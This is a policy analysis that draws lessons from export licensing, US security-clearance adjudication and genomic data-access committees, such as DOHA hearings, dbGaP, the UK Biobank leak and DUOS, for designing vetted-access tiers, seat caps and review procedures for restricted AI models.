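Even after the licence requirement ended, Anthropic consulted the government about restoring Mythos to its other Glasswing partners. Officials therefore kept some influence over who got the model, but a refused organisation had no formal rule to challenge. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew BIS had tools to limit a model's spread if they ignored the voluntary process in the President's June executive order.

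BIS has since published a rule on a related kind of remote access. On 16 November, the rule added controls on certain foreign data-centre activities that involve remote access to computing power, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

### What developers could borrow

A developer could copy the notice of intent to deny with little effort. If Anthropic could confirm only one tester's certificate at the three-person firm, it could tell the firm before refusing and let it send the other tester's certificate. This would save the firm from starting again and the reviewer from reading a second application. A developer could also keep BIS's allowance for secrecy for cases where it needs to hide its tests.

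The rule that treats an agency's silence as no objection would suit the highest access tiers, where a developer consults the government. It would stop one slow office from delaying a power company's application indefinitely, and the developer would still have to decide for itself. It would be a poor rule for the developer's own review, because an applicant could gain access without anyone having checked it.

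A developer could use the cybersecurity exception as a model for opening lower-risk work to a whole class of users. It could let anyone do certain kinds of testing if they have verified their identity and attest that the system's owner has agreed. The developer would then check a sample of the attestations against the retained prompts and reserve detailed reviews for exploit development.

But ninety days would be far too long. Mythos 5.2 followed Mythos 5.1 within about 70 days, so an applicant who waited the full period could find that the model it applied for was no longer the latest. BIS must be careful before approving a machine tool because it cannot easily get the tool back, whereas a developer can start with limited access and switch it off.

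A developer can realistically check nationality in a vetted programme, where applicants already show a passport, but not on a public model with hundreds of millions of users. However, nationality is weak evidence of whether someone will misuse their access. A US-only rule would exclude a security officer at a Canadian hospital but not an American ransomware gang. It is more useful to consider, as Anthropic already does, whether someone could force an organisation to hand over its access. A developer can do that without excluding all of the organisation's foreign staff.

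## What does security-clearance adjudication show about reasons and hearings?

A security clearance is a decision that a person may see classified information up to a certain level, such as Secret or Top Secret. It resembles vetted access more closely than an export licence does, because it depends mainly on how far the government trusts a person. When the US government doubts that it can trust a defence contractor's employee with classified information, the employee gets a written list of concerns, a hearing before an administrative judge and a chance to question the government's witnesses. This is stronger protection than a refused exporter gets, since the exporter can appeal only to the agency that refused it.

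### From sponsor to decision

People can apply for a clearance only if an employer with classified work sponsors them. The applicant fills in a long questionnaire about past jobs, relatives, debts, drug use and foreign contacts. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) checks the answers against records and, for higher levels, interviews people who know the applicant. DCSA carries out about 95% of federal background investigations, according to *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

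An adjudicator then applies the 13 guidelines in the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), often called SEAD 4. They cover:

- allegiance to the US, foreign influence and preference for a foreign country
- personal conduct, criminal conduct and sexual behaviour
- finances, alcohol, drugs and psychological conditions
- handling of protected information, use of information technology and outside activities

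Each guideline explains the concern, then lists conditions that may disqualify someone and conditions that may mitigate it. For example, unauthorised use of a computer system may disqualify an applicant, but it counts for less if it happened long ago and is unlikely to recur.

The adjudicator must also consider the "whole person", using nine factors that include how serious and recent the conduct was, the person's age and motive at the time, and whether they have changed. A single serious fact or a pattern of smaller ones can be enough for a refusal. The adjudicator must resolve any doubt in favour of national security, but can also recommend approval with a warning, or approval with an exception if specific measures would make the risk manageable.

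Even with such detailed criteria, applicants can know what they have to argue but not whether they will win, because two careful judges could apply the criteria differently. In *ISCR Case No. 24-00802*, administrative judge Foreman (2025) considered a cybersecurity analyst whose previous employer had fired him for visiting gaming and shopping sites at work. In his security interview, the analyst first suggested that he had lost the job because he would not relocate, and admitted the real reason only when the investigator confronted him with the evidence. The guidelines excuse a false answer if the person corrects it promptly, before being confronted with the facts. Foreman found this condition met because the analyst's quick admission served the rule's purpose. A stricter judge could have applied the same wording and refused the clearance.

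### A contractor's right to answer

If the adjudicator cannot approve a contractor's employee, the government sends a statement of reasons that lists each allegation under its guideline. According to Jones in *DOHA Hearings*, the employee then has 20 days from receipt to send a sworn answer that admits or denies each allegation, and must request any hearing in that answer. Jones adds that if the answer shows the allegations are unfounded, the government's lawyer can withdraw the statement before a judge is involved.

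Otherwise the case goes to the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals (DOHA). Its judges are Defense Department lawyers, so they are not independent in the way a court is, but they do not work for the agency that raised the concern. Hearings usually take place by video. The government must first prove any disputed facts by "substantial evidence", a lower standard than "more likely than not". The applicant then has to persuade the judge that a clearance is clearly consistent with the national interest. Applicants pay for their own lawyers, even if they win. The judge cannot compel anyone to testify, so a supervisor can decline to appear.

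An applicant can instead ask the judge to decide on the written record, as the analyst did without a lawyer. The government sent him its evidence, including his former employer's claim, made after an audit covering seven days, that he had billed 83.58 hours he had not worked. He could challenge the figure only because he had seen it, and he replied that it could not be right because he worked 40 hours a week. Foreman did not settle how the employer had calculated it.

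Either side can appeal within 15 days of the judge's decision. Three members of the Appeal Board review the decision for errors and accept no new evidence. An applicant who loses must wait a year from the judge's decision before reapplying, and an employer must again file the request.

### A sister in Israel

*ISCR Case No. 24-02063* concerned a 35-year-old software engineer who had worked for a defence contractor since 2022. His American-born sister lived in Israel with her husband, and both had served in the Israeli army. On 27 March 2025 the Defense Department sent him a statement of reasons under the foreign influence guideline. The department was concerned that someone might pressure him through his relatives, or that his ties to them might conflict with his duty to protect secrets, but it did not accuse him of doing anything wrong.

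He admitted the facts about the couple, so the dispute was over how much those facts mattered. His sister testified that she had left active duty in 2019, that her employer had no dealings with the Israeli government and that her loyalty in any conflict would be to the US. She and her husband planned to move there. A colleague and two friends also spoke for him. These witnesses appeared at the second hearing, which was delayed until January because a government shutdown put every DOHA judge on leave for six weeks.

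In *ISCR Case No. 24-02063* (Cefola, 2026), the judge granted the engineer's clearance on 29 January and took only a few sentences to explain why the concern was mitigated. The engineer's contact with the couple was casual and about family matters, and the couple would soon be living in the US.

The government appealed. On 16 April the DOHA Appeal Board sent the case back in *ISCR Case No. 24-02063* (2026) because the reasons were inadequate. The sister had actually testified that the move would take a few years, and the couple had filed no papers. The Board held that a possible future move was irrelevant to mitigation. It also doubted that the contact was casual, since the relatives had an active group chat and followed each other's results on a health tracker. The Board told Cefola to describe the foreign government involved, including its history of intelligence gathering, state which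 mitigating conditions applied, and explain how the evidence met each part of them.

By then the US and Israel were at war with Iran, so Cefola asked for up-to-date facts. The sister swore that the Israeli army had not recalled her and that the couple had hired an immigration law firm. On 26 May Cefola granted the clearance again, 14 months after the statement of reasons.

The second decision still did not do everything the Board had asked. Cefola described Israel as a close ally and discussed terrorism in the region, but did not discuss Israeli intelligence gathering or state which mitigating conditions applied. Cefola again relied on casual contact and the planned move, and repeated that the engineer's parents had fled the Holocaust, although the Board had written that two of his grandparents had. Requiring written reasons made these weaknesses easy to find, but did not ensure that the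 judge corrected them.

The government, rather than the applicant, used the reasons to challenge the first decision. Developers might therefore want reviewers to record reasons for approvals as well as refusals. A supervisor who reads "known firm, seems fine" can then ask what the reviewer checked, and may catch a wrong approval before it leads to harm.

### Why contractors get hearings, and what the government can withhold

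Contractors' employees get hearings largely because of a case brought by William Greene, an aeronautical engineer who lost his clearance in 1953 over alleged communist associations. The government relied on statements from people whom Greene could not identify or question. He lost his job and could not find other work in his field. In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), the Supreme Court held that neither Congress nor the President had authorised taking away a person's livelihood through such a procedure. The Court did not decide whether the Constitution would have allowed the procedure if they had.

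President Eisenhower responded in 1960 with Executive Order 10865. It gives contractors' employees a statement of reasons, a chance to reply and appear in person, and generally a right to cross-examine people who gave evidence against them. President Clinton's Executive Order 12968 (1995) set minimum procedures for a wider group that includes government employees. They get a written explanation, access to documents as far as the law allows, and an appeal to a panel of at least three people, two of them from outside the security field.

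Both orders let the government withhold information to protect national security. It can keep an intelligence informant's name secret, for example, if a senior official certifies that revealing it would do substantial harm. The applicant instead gets a summary that is as detailed as security permits. The summary might mention repeated meetings with a foreign official but leave out the dates and places the applicant would need to prove they were somewhere else. If the case against a contractor's employee depends partly on evidence the employee could not challenge, only the Secretary of Defense can make the final decision to refuse, after personally reviewing the record.

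Courts offer refused applicants limited help. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Navy refused a clearance to a labourer at a submarine base, who then lost his job. The Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review whether the refusal was right. It reasoned that nobody has a right to a clearance and that these decisions "should err, if they must, on the side of denials". Jones points out that the holding was narrow, covering only one board and one kind of appeal. Lower courts have often applied it more widely to avoid judging the merits of refusals, though they may still hear some constitutional claims.

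### How long it takes and how many people fail

A contractor's employee typically waits more than six months. ClearanceJobs, a news and recruitment site for people with clearances, reports these averages for the third quarter of the 2026 fiscal year, from April to June:

| Stage | Top Secret | Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 20 days | 21 days |
| Investigation | 97 days | 59 days |
| Adjudication | 126 days | 117 days |
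| Total | 243 days | 197 days |

Adjudication now takes longer than the investigation. Hiring more investigators would therefore not fix the largest delay.

ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) gives first-quarter figures of 227 and 156 days. The new figures cover all cases, but those covered only the fastest 90%, so comparing them does not show how much waits have grown. The slowest tenth probably included many of the contested cases. GAO also found that 86% of the official timing data it checked for mid-2024 was inaccurate, a third of it by 20% or more. Much of what the government told Congress and the public between 2020 and 2024 understated the delays.

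Contested cases can take years, even when the applicant eventually wins. In *ISCR Case No. 25-00268*, Hyams (2026) cleared an applicant with foreign ties about 21 months after the application. The wait was almost three years in *ISCR Case No. 25-00122* (Hale, 2026) and more than four in *ISCR Case No. 22-02039* (Price, 2026). These three cases are not a representative sample, but they show that the process can last longer than many jobs do.

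Two reports from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees reform of the vetting system, give different figures for the backlog. The *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) gives 121,000 pending investigations for the third quarter, while the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) gives more than 152,000. The larger figure may include more of the investigations prompted by an alert about someone who already has a clearance, which rose from 9,000 to 27,000 during the quarter.

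There is no single official refusal rate either. In fiscal 2021 the Defense Department's main adjudication office closed 836,461 cases and recorded 1,810 denials and revocations, or about 0.2%, as Jones, in *Security Clearance Denial Rates*, calculates. The total included decisions other than clearances, so 0.2% is not a true refusal rate. The last official table to name agencies, for fiscal 2015, shows large differences:

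| Agency | Initial cases denied | Revoked at reinvestigation |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | 8.5% | 0.5% |
| National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency | 7.0% | 0.6% |
| National Security Agency | 6.1% | 2.3% |
| FBI | 0.1% | 2.0% |
| State Department | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Jones explains that the FBI and State Department could stop processing people who failed an earlier suitability check, and those people did not count as clearance denials. The FBI was therefore not necessarily more lenient than the CIA. The export applications that officials returned without action are a similar case. Sponsorship probably lowers the denial rate too, because employers have little reason to put forward someone they expect to fail. If Anthropic or OpenAI published a refusal rate, readers would need to know how many applicants had withdrawn, stalled or received a lower tier than they requested.

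### Starting early, moving between agencies and staying approved

Officials can let someone start work while the investigation continues by making a preliminary determination, based on clean forms, fingerprints and the most informative record checks. About 80% of people in vetting can start this way, although only about half of agencies supplied data. In the third quarter, preliminary determinations took an average of 11 days for moderate-risk positions and 24 for high-risk ones. An interim clearance works similarly but also gives temporary access to classified information.

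Interim access is easier to lose than a full clearance. Jones notes that the DOHA procedure does not apply when the government withdraws an interim clearance during an investigation. Accepting weaker protection in return for early access seems reasonable if the interim period is short. It seems much less reasonable if the investigation takes two years, because the person then depends for that long on access that officials can remove without a hearing.

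Reciprocity, also called transfer of trust, means one agency accepts another's decision instead of vetting the person again. Within the Defense Department, a transfer to a position at the same or a lower level takes about two days. GAO had no reliable data on how often reciprocity works across the government. Agencies also record refusals in shared databases, so a mistake at one agency can affect an applicant's case at another.

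The government used to reinvestigate people with clearances every few years. Under continuous vetting, automated checks of criminal, financial and other records run throughout a person's career. DCSA stopped accepting most orders for periodic reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, and about 984,000 contractor employees are enrolled in continuous vetting. The government can now learn of an arrest within days instead of years, but somebody still has to decide what it means. Companies told DCSA that it had no clear deadline for resolving alerts. An employee with an open alert may keep working on one project but be unable to move to another.

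### Foreign ties and fair treatment

The guidelines forbid discrimination by race or national origin, but they also count close relatives abroad as a possible risk. Immigrants and their children are more likely to have such relatives, so an applicant born in Taiwan may have to explain a phone call to a parent that would need no explanation if the parent lived in Texas. Treatment can differ even more depending on the country, because adjudicators must consider whether it is known to target Americans for secrets or is associated with terrorism. The engineer with a sister in Israel benefited from evidence of a close alliance, an argument that would not have been available if she had served in the Chinese army.

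Milder restrictions can also cause resentment. For years the State Department could give diplomats a clearance on condition that they did not serve in a particular country. Asian American diplomats complained that these restrictions fell heavily on them and treated their family background as a sign of disloyalty. Secretary of State Antony Blinken announced an end to the practice in 2023.

Such complaints cannot show how common biased decisions are. The Performance Accountability Council's reports do not break down waiting times or outcomes by race, origin or foreign ties. Even if they did, a higher refusal rate for one group could come from different family circumstances, different jobs or biased adjudicators. The published decisions do not solve this problem, because they cover only people who contested their cases as far as a judge. Two weeks after Hale cleared one applicant with foreign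 ties, Harvey (2026) refused another in *ISCR Case No. 25-00962*, possibly just because the facts were different.

A more informative study would give trained adjudicators borderline files that were identical except for a randomly assigned applicant name. If applicants with Chinese names failed more often, that would be evidence of bias. Changing the country where a relative lives would not test for bias in the same way, because the guidelines tell adjudicators to consider the country. A developer could run the same experiment on its own reviewers in a few days, using invented applicants. It would be especially useful at Anthropic, which considers an organisation's location.

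### What would suit a bug hunter who needs access this week?

Publishing mitigating conditions would work well in AI access programmes too. A developer could list a criminal conviction as a concern, along with what would reduce that concern, such as the applicant's age at the time, the years that have passed and a record of authorised work. Suppose a bug hunter has a conviction for breaking into a university's computers at 19. She is now 31 and has spent eight years reporting flaws to companies that invited her to look for them. She would know from the published conditions to send her bug-bounty history with her application. A fixed ban on people with convictions, like the one for dangerous pathogens, would exclude her forever, while a reviewer who ignored the conviction would miss relevant evidence.

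The security-clearance rule that any doubt counts against the applicant should not apply to every tier of access. By the earlier calculation of harm and benefit, refusing everyone with more than a 1-in-1,000 chance of misusing access makes sense only if one misuse does at least 999 times as much harm as one legitimate user does good. That ratio is unlikely for help with malware analysis.

A sponsor would be a poor requirement for similar reasons. Sponsorship gives the government a responsible employer and discourages casual applications, but the bug hunter works for herself. A bug-bounty platform could vouch for her because it has seen her reports. Programmes should accept that as evidence but not require it, because people who report flaws directly to software makers would have nobody to ask.

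She also cannot wait 197 days. Anthropic already grants Defense Access while it reviews an application for a higher tier, which works much like an interim clearance. The government's clearance system suggests that the developer should set a deadline for the final decision when it makes an interim grant, and should tell users what concern led it to withdraw one. The government also uses software to adjudicate simple cases, a practice 39 agencies had adopted by the third quarter. A developer could do the same for applicants with clean, verifiable evidence and save its reviewers for people like her.

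Reciprocity between developers could save more time. A testing firm that has passed Anthropic's review could agree to share the result with OpenAI, which would then run only its own additional checks. This would save a three-person firm a lot of time. But if Anthropic approved an attacker by mistake, the attacker would get access to both companies' models, so the arrangement would suit lower tiers better. Developers should be more careful about sharing refusals. If Anthropic refused the bug hunter by mistake and OpenAI learned only that she had been refused, OpenAI might refuse her too, and the two refusals would start to look like independent judgments.

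After an applicant gets access, her identity will change little, but a firm's ownership, accreditation and staff will change, and a developer could easily check these automatically. The developer should set a deadline for a person to review each alert. Until then, it should keep low-risk access running unless there is evidence of an attack, because cutting off access over an expired certificate could interrupt an incident response.

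A full hearing would rarely be worth the delay. Most disputes over the bug hunter's conviction would be about how much weight to give an admitted fact, and she could make her case in writing once she had seen the concern. A conversation is more useful when the reviewer has to decide whether to believe someone. If her prompts seem to show an attack on a hospital and she insists the hospital hired her, a video call with her and the hospital's head of security could settle it in half an hour.

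## What do research-data access committees show about review by peers?

A research-data access committee decides whether a particular researcher may use a particular dataset for a stated purpose. This is a narrower permission than a security clearance, which lets a person work on many classified projects. Committee members often know the applicant's field, so they can judge whether the research plan makes sense.

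Health researchers need these committees because deleting a name does not make a genome anonymous. Someone who already had a volunteer's DNA results, perhaps from an ancestry website, could find the matching record in a research dataset and read the volunteer's diagnoses. Volunteers also agreed to particular uses when they gave their samples, and some allowed research on only one disease. *Leveraging Algorithms to Improve Decision-Making Workflows for Genomic Data Access and Management* (Rahimzadeh, Lawson and colleagues, 2022) reports that committees generally check whether the volunteers' consent covers the proposed use, whether the researcher is qualified, and whether the project has the ethical approvals it needs.

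### A request to dbGaP

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, runs dbGaP, a database that links people's genes to their traits and illnesses. Suppose an assistant professor wants data from a heart study to look for genes that affect blood pressure. The steps below follow NIH's *Controlled-Access Data Repository Guidebook* (2025), which sets common rules for dbGaP and similar databases.

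The professor can apply because she is a permanent employee and supervises the people who will use the data, but a postdoctoral researcher in her laboratory could not. She must use her university email address because NIH rejects requests from personal accounts such as Gmail. In her research use statement, she gives her objectives, study design and analysis plan, and explains how the work fits the limits on the data. If the volunteers agreed only to research on heart disease, a study of blood pressure probably fits, but a study of intelligence does not.

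A signing official, who can legally bind the university, then certifies the request, attesting that the professor works there and meets NIH's criteria. Nobody may hold two roles on a request, so the professor cannot sign for herself. A collaborator at another university normally files a separate request with the same title and wording, which that university's signing official must certify.

The request then goes to an NIH committee, which compares the statement with the limits on the data. According to *Cloud-based biomedical data storage and analysis for genomic research*, which committee reviews the request usually depends on which NIH institute registered the study. The committee's members are federal employees who understand the science, as peers would, but are not the professor's academic rivals.

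The professor and her university sign an agreement on how they will use and protect the data. Approval lasts at most 12 months. To renew it, she reports her progress, publications, any intellectual property and any breaches of the terms. NIH also checks her identity and the official's again. When the project ends, she and the university must make sure every copy has been destroyed. NIH can suspend or end access if they break the agreement.

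Other databases divide the work differently. UK Biobank, which holds genetic and health data on 500,000 British volunteers, has its own access committee and typically charges researchers a few thousand pounds for a three-year project. The European Genome-phenome Archive stores data free of charge but leaves each decision to a committee chosen by the group that deposited the data. Waiting times therefore vary from group to group, and a refused researcher can only ask the same committee to reconsider, because the archive cannot overrule it. The scientists who collected a dataset may also have to decide whether a competitor can use it.

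### Approval rates and waiting times

Committees approve most of the requests they receive. *Data sharing in clinical trials* reports that, from November 2012 to October 2016, the National Cancer Institute approved 199 of 215 requests for data from one large American cancer-screening trial (93%) and 214 of 240 for another (89%). It turned down projects mostly because the data could not answer the researcher's question. Such a refusal may save the researcher months of work, and it shows that scientific reviewers are good at spotting plans that will not work. The figures provide no evidence that reviewers were catching people with bad intentions, or that many such people applied.

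Applicants report much longer waits for data than committee members do. *Practical Barriers and Ethical Challenges in Genetic Data Sharing* (2014) surveyed researchers, 80 of whom had obtained data from dbGaP. Of these, 37.5% said their first application took less than three months, and another 37.5% said three to four months. *Achieving Procedural Parity in Managing Access to Genomic and Related Health Data* (Lawson, Rahimzadeh and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 35 members of committees around the world in 2022. About 36% said their committee finished a review in less than a week, and 27% said it took at least four weeks. The researchers included the time they spent on the form and at their own university, while the committee members counted only their own review. A developer that reports how fast its reviewers work could similarly understate how long applicants wait.

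Dementias Platform UK, which passes requests to the committees of dozens of separate studies, sets them a target of 28 days for decisions. *The Dementias Platform UK (DPUK) Data Portal* reports a median of 28 days and a mean of 40, so roughly half the decisions met the target and a few took much longer. If a committee has not replied after 200 days, the platform closes the request and the researcher gets no access. The US export rule, by contrast, treats a reviewing agency's silence as no objection.

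Applicants cause some of the delay. In the survey by Lawson and colleagues, 71% of committee members named incomplete forms as a common cause, 34% named checking the researcher's identity and 23% named checking whether the institution was legitimate. But 71% also said that committee work was not part of their job description, so they presumably fitted it around other duties. The survey was small, and the researchers recruited some respondents from a working group they led on standardising committees. People in that group may have been unusually aware of the problems.

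### Why two committees can disagree

The same survey found that 41% of committees required a unanimous decision and another 41% a majority. Suppose five members review a reasonable request, and each has a 90% chance of voting for it, independently of the others. The chance that all five approve is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, while the chance that at least three approve is about 99%. Real members discuss requests and influence each other, so the difference would be smaller in practice, but a committee that requires unanimity could still refuse a request that a majority-rule committee whose members held the same views would approve.

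Members also read the rules differently. In the survey, 29% said disagreements over what the data-sharing terms allowed were a common cause of delay. Universities' requirements also varied. In the 2014 survey of dbGaP users, 16% had needed a full ethics board review, 38% had needed a quicker one, and 35% said their institution had waived the requirement or never had one.

*NIH Controlled-Access Data Repository Security and Operational Standards* (Jacobs, 2026) describes an internal finding from 2021 that NIH had no common framework for sharing data and that its committees rarely communicated. NIH responded with the guidebook's uniform rules, which cover more than 40 databases. It later moved the deadline for the new access process from November 2025 to January 2026.

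Uniform forms do not give refused researchers a way to challenge the decision. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, write that appealing an NIH committee's decision is difficult or impossible. They cite complaints from scientists that some decisions seemed arbitrary or intended to block unpopular lines of research. Complaints cannot show how often this happens, but sending identical test requests to several committees would at least show how often the committees disagree.

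### When approved users leak the data

In April 2026 UK Biobank found its volunteers' data for sale on a Chinese website owned by Alibaba. The charity's chief executive, Collins, explained in *A message to our participants* that UK Biobank had itself made the data available to researchers at three academic institutions, which had passed its review and signed its contract. The records contained no names or addresses. Alibaba removed the listings, and UK Biobank was told that nobody had bought the data.

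The data had leaked before. The Next Web's *UK Biobank’s 500,000 genomes were listed for sale on Alibaba* reports that an investigation in March had found the data exposed dozens of times on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. Researchers who post their analysis can easily include a file of participants' records by accident. In its June review, UK Biobank (2026) apologised for being too slow to police how researchers used the data. The reviewers included the chair of the committee that handles access, although BioNews' *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations* describes the review as independent.

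UK Biobank suspended the three institutions and then closed its research platform to everyone. It planned to begin reopening in September. By 13 November, according to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), researchers had been without access for about half a year. A security company had confirmed that the platform was safe, but UK Biobank was still waiting for the government and the health service's data controllers to agree. Thousands of honest researchers therefore lost access because of the actions of a few. UK Biobank probably had little choice, because it could not quickly tell who else had taken data out. An AI developer that keeps a record of each user's prompts should be able to close one account and leave the rest open.

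In the US, NIH had already cut off access to its controlled data on 4 April 2025 for institutions in China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela, according to its *Implementation Update* (2025). An NIH spokesperson told Fierce Biotech that this also ended projects already under way (*NIH blocks researchers in China, Russia and other countries from multiple databases*). The rule depends on the institution's location, whereas the deemed-export rule depends on the person's nationality. An American at a university in Hong Kong is therefore excluded, but the notice does not bar a Chinese scientist at a university in Ohio.

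The Next Web identified the three institutions in the UK Biobank case as Chinese, which gives the NIH rule some support. A government can more easily force a laboratory on its own territory to hand over data, and NIH would find it hard to enforce a contract in China. But the ban also excluded every Chinese cancer researcher who had kept to the terms, and it would not prevent an American laboratory from posting records on GitHub by mistake. The British government took a less absolute approach. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026), published on 2 July, sets out what publicly funded databases should consider when deciding on applications from abroad.

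Security rules can also exclude researchers in the United States. In October 2025, Wake Forest CTSI's *Important Update on NIH Data Access and Security Compliance* (2025) told the university's researchers that it had paused their access to dbGaP while it added the security measures required by NIH's new standards, which contain 110 controls. A university with a medical school can eventually meet these standards, but a small college may decide that one geneticist's project is not worth the expense. NIH would not record that decision as a refusal.

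### Matching permissions by computer

Part of a committee's work is comparing what the volunteers allowed with what the researcher wants to do. Software can make that comparison if both are described in the same fixed terms. The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health, an international group, wrote a vocabulary for this purpose called the Data Use Ontology. The Broad Institute, a genomics centre in Massachusetts, built a program that uses it, called the Data Use Oversight System (DUOS). *Empirical validation of an automated approach to data use oversight* (2021) introduced the program.

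The terms form a hierarchy. "Health, medical or biomedical research" sits below "general research use", because all health research is research. DUOS recommends approval if the requested use is the same as the permitted one or sits below it:

| Volunteers allowed | Researcher wants | Match? |
|---|---|---|
| General research | Health research | Yes |
| Health research | Health research | Yes |
| Health research | General research | No |

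Terms can be combined, so a dataset might allow only research on one disease, and only by non-profit organisations.

Rahimzadeh and colleagues report that DUOS reached the same decision as human committees on all 51 requests in a comparison. This is encouraging, but with only 51 cases, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. And if the committees approved about nine in ten of these requests, as in the cancer trials, a program that approved everything would have agreed with them about 46 times. It would be more useful to know how many of the committees' refusals DUOS matched. Two of the paper's four authors worked at the Broad Institute.

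DUOS also depends on researchers to choose terms that describe their studies honestly. If someone labels a study of intelligence as heart research, the software will compare the wrong description with the consent form and find a match. Every committee member interviewed in *A qualitative interview study to determine barriers and facilitators* rejected full automation. They doubted that software could recognise a study that met the formal terms but might still harm a community, for example by stigmatising it.

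DUOS currently gives the committee a recommendation, and people make the decision. Committees can also save time without software. In a European diabetes project described in *The governance structure for data access in the DIRECT consortium*, a small executive group approved straightforward requests at once, and only complicated ones went to the full committee and then to the project's management board.

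### Data that researchers can use but not take away

The other remedy is to keep the data on a protected computer system, called a secure research environment, instead of sending people copies. The professor logs in to run her analysis, and somebody checks her results before they leave the system. She could take out a graph of blood pressure by age, but not a table showing one 94-year-old with a rare disease in a small town, because a neighbour could work out who it was.

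British data holders organise these controls under the Five Safes, which HDR UK's *How to strengthen health data research following the UK Biobank incident* lists as safe people, projects, data, settings and outputs. Each control is meant to cover for failures in the others. If a committee approves the wrong person, the check on outputs may still stop records from leaving.

UK Biobank already required researchers to work on its own platform before the April leak. The platform was well protected against outsiders, but it had no strict limit on the size of the files that researchers could export, so insiders could take the data out. The leak therefore seems to be a failure of export controls rather than of the whole approach. UK Biobank has since announced a limit on file size and daily monitoring of exports. It is also developing an automated check that it hoped to have ready around the end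 of 2026. These measures cannot recover copies that researchers downloaded earlier, a problem that UK Biobank listed separately among its planned actions.

### From patients' records to pathogens

Bloomfield and colleagues propose using secure environments for data that could teach an AI model to design dangerous viruses. They divide biological data into five levels:

| Level | Typical data | Proposed access |
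|---|---|---|
| 0 | Most biological data | Open |
| 1 | Genomes and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with logs and limits on bulk downloads |
| 2 | Which animals a virus can infect and how well it survives outside them | Verified identity and a hardware key |
| 3 | How easily a human virus spreads, causes disease or escapes immunity | Approval of each use, in a secure environment |
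| 4 | Changes that make a potential pandemic virus worse than its known forms | Screening in advance and the strictest secure environment |

The proposal rests on evidence that training data shapes what a biology model can do. The developers of ESM3 and Evo 2, two such models, left out certain viral data, and the models then did poorly on tasks involving those viruses. When some of the researchers behind the proposal trained Evo 2 further on data about viruses that infect humans, it became better at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity. Leaving data out of a model therefore works only as long as other people cannot get the data and train the model on it.

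The researchers reserve the highest levels for measurements of what viruses do, because they assume that models learn less from genetic sequences alone. They acknowledge that some models already predict from sequences alone how well a virus will grow, and that the levels would need revising if this became common. The rules would cover only new data, because nobody can withdraw what is already public.

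Secure environments have worked well for health statistics, but training a large AI model inside one would need far more computing power. The researchers want Congress to pay for a shared system so that small laboratories are not excluded. They would also ban the export of any model trained on the most hazardous data, since the model itself could be dangerous outside the environment. During a major outbreak, they would lift the restrictions on data about the virus responsible.

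They also want to avoid repeating NIH's mistakes. An independent board would write rules specific enough that similar cases get the same answer. Scientists would be guaranteed a decision by a set deadline and could appeal to a neutral body. The rules would apply to private companies as well as to laboratories with government grants.

### Where the comparison with AI models breaks down

A gated AI model is already somewhat like a secure research environment, because users never receive the model itself. But the two differ in what users want to take away. The professor wants an average, and the committee is worried about individual records, so a checker can release the average and withhold the records. The hospital's penetration tester wants a working exploit, which is the very thing the developer is worried about, and no check on outputs can make an exploit safe to release.

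Committees can also check a request against the consent form, which records what the volunteers agreed to allow. Developers have no equivalent, because the people whom a misused model might harm have not agreed to anything. A reviewer has to estimate how dangerous the request is, and two sensible people may give very different estimates. DUOS's success at comparing fixed terms is therefore weak evidence that software could judge applications for model access.

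For penetration testing, though, the hospital's consent matters because it owns the system. A developer could adopt the signing-official role by asking the hospital to co-sign. It would send a link to the hospital's head of security, at an address it had found itself, and ask which systems the tester may attack and on which dates. Replying would take the hospital a few minutes, and the reply would be much harder to fake than the redacted report that Anthropic accepts from small firms. The developer could record the permission in a fixed set of terms, as DUOS does, and use software to flag work on any other system. The software would not catch a tester who pasted in another company's code and called it the hospital's.

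A signature from the applicant's own employer is less useful. It proves that the person works there and gives the institution a reason to supervise them, since the institution could lose its access too. The three institutions in the UK Biobank case had signed, but the data still appeared on Alibaba.

The professor's research use statement would suit a vaccine laboratory better than a hospital's incident-response team. The laboratory has a plan, an ethics approval and an end date, and OpenAI already limits its biology customers to the work they described. The hospital team cannot describe an attack before it happens, and if it had to file a new statement for each incident, the attack would be over before the committee met. For such a team, a developer could approve a kind of work and check the retained prompts at an annual renewal.

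Outside experts would help most with unusual biology applications, where a general reviewer may not know whether an experiment makes sense. In cybersecurity, the people best able to judge a small testing firm's methods often work for its competitors. These reviewers would see the names of the firm's clients and might gain from a refusal. A developer could remove the names and ask the expert only a limited question, such as whether the work described needs exploit development. The developer would still make the decision itself.

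## How should limited places and reviewer time be shared out?

Even a developer that could identify every honest applicant might not be able to admit them all at once. Its computing power is limited, its reviewers can decide only so many applications a day, and it may be willing to trust only a limited number of people with its most dangerous capabilities. These shortages need different remedies, since buying more chips doesn't speed up reviews, and hiring more reviewers doesn't make it safe to let 10,000 people write exploits.

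Computing power is the easiest resource to share, because a developer can give each customer a little. Anthropic lets customers on its Max and Ultra plans use up to half of their weekly allowance on Mythos and Fable models. After that, they can buy credits or switch to another model.

### Seat caps and decision targets

Anthropic's October rules for the Cyber Verification Program put numbers on the other two limits:

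| Tier | Approved users per organisation | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Up to 75 | Two weeks, but reviews are running late |
| Specialized Access | Up to 25 | None |

Because the caps apply to each organisation, they limit the damage that one careless organisation can cause, but not how many people hold Red Team Access across the whole programme. If each user had a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of having their access stolen (an invented figure), an organisation with 25 users would have about a 2.5% chance of at least one theft in a year. The chance would be about 7% with 75 users and more than 50% with 750.

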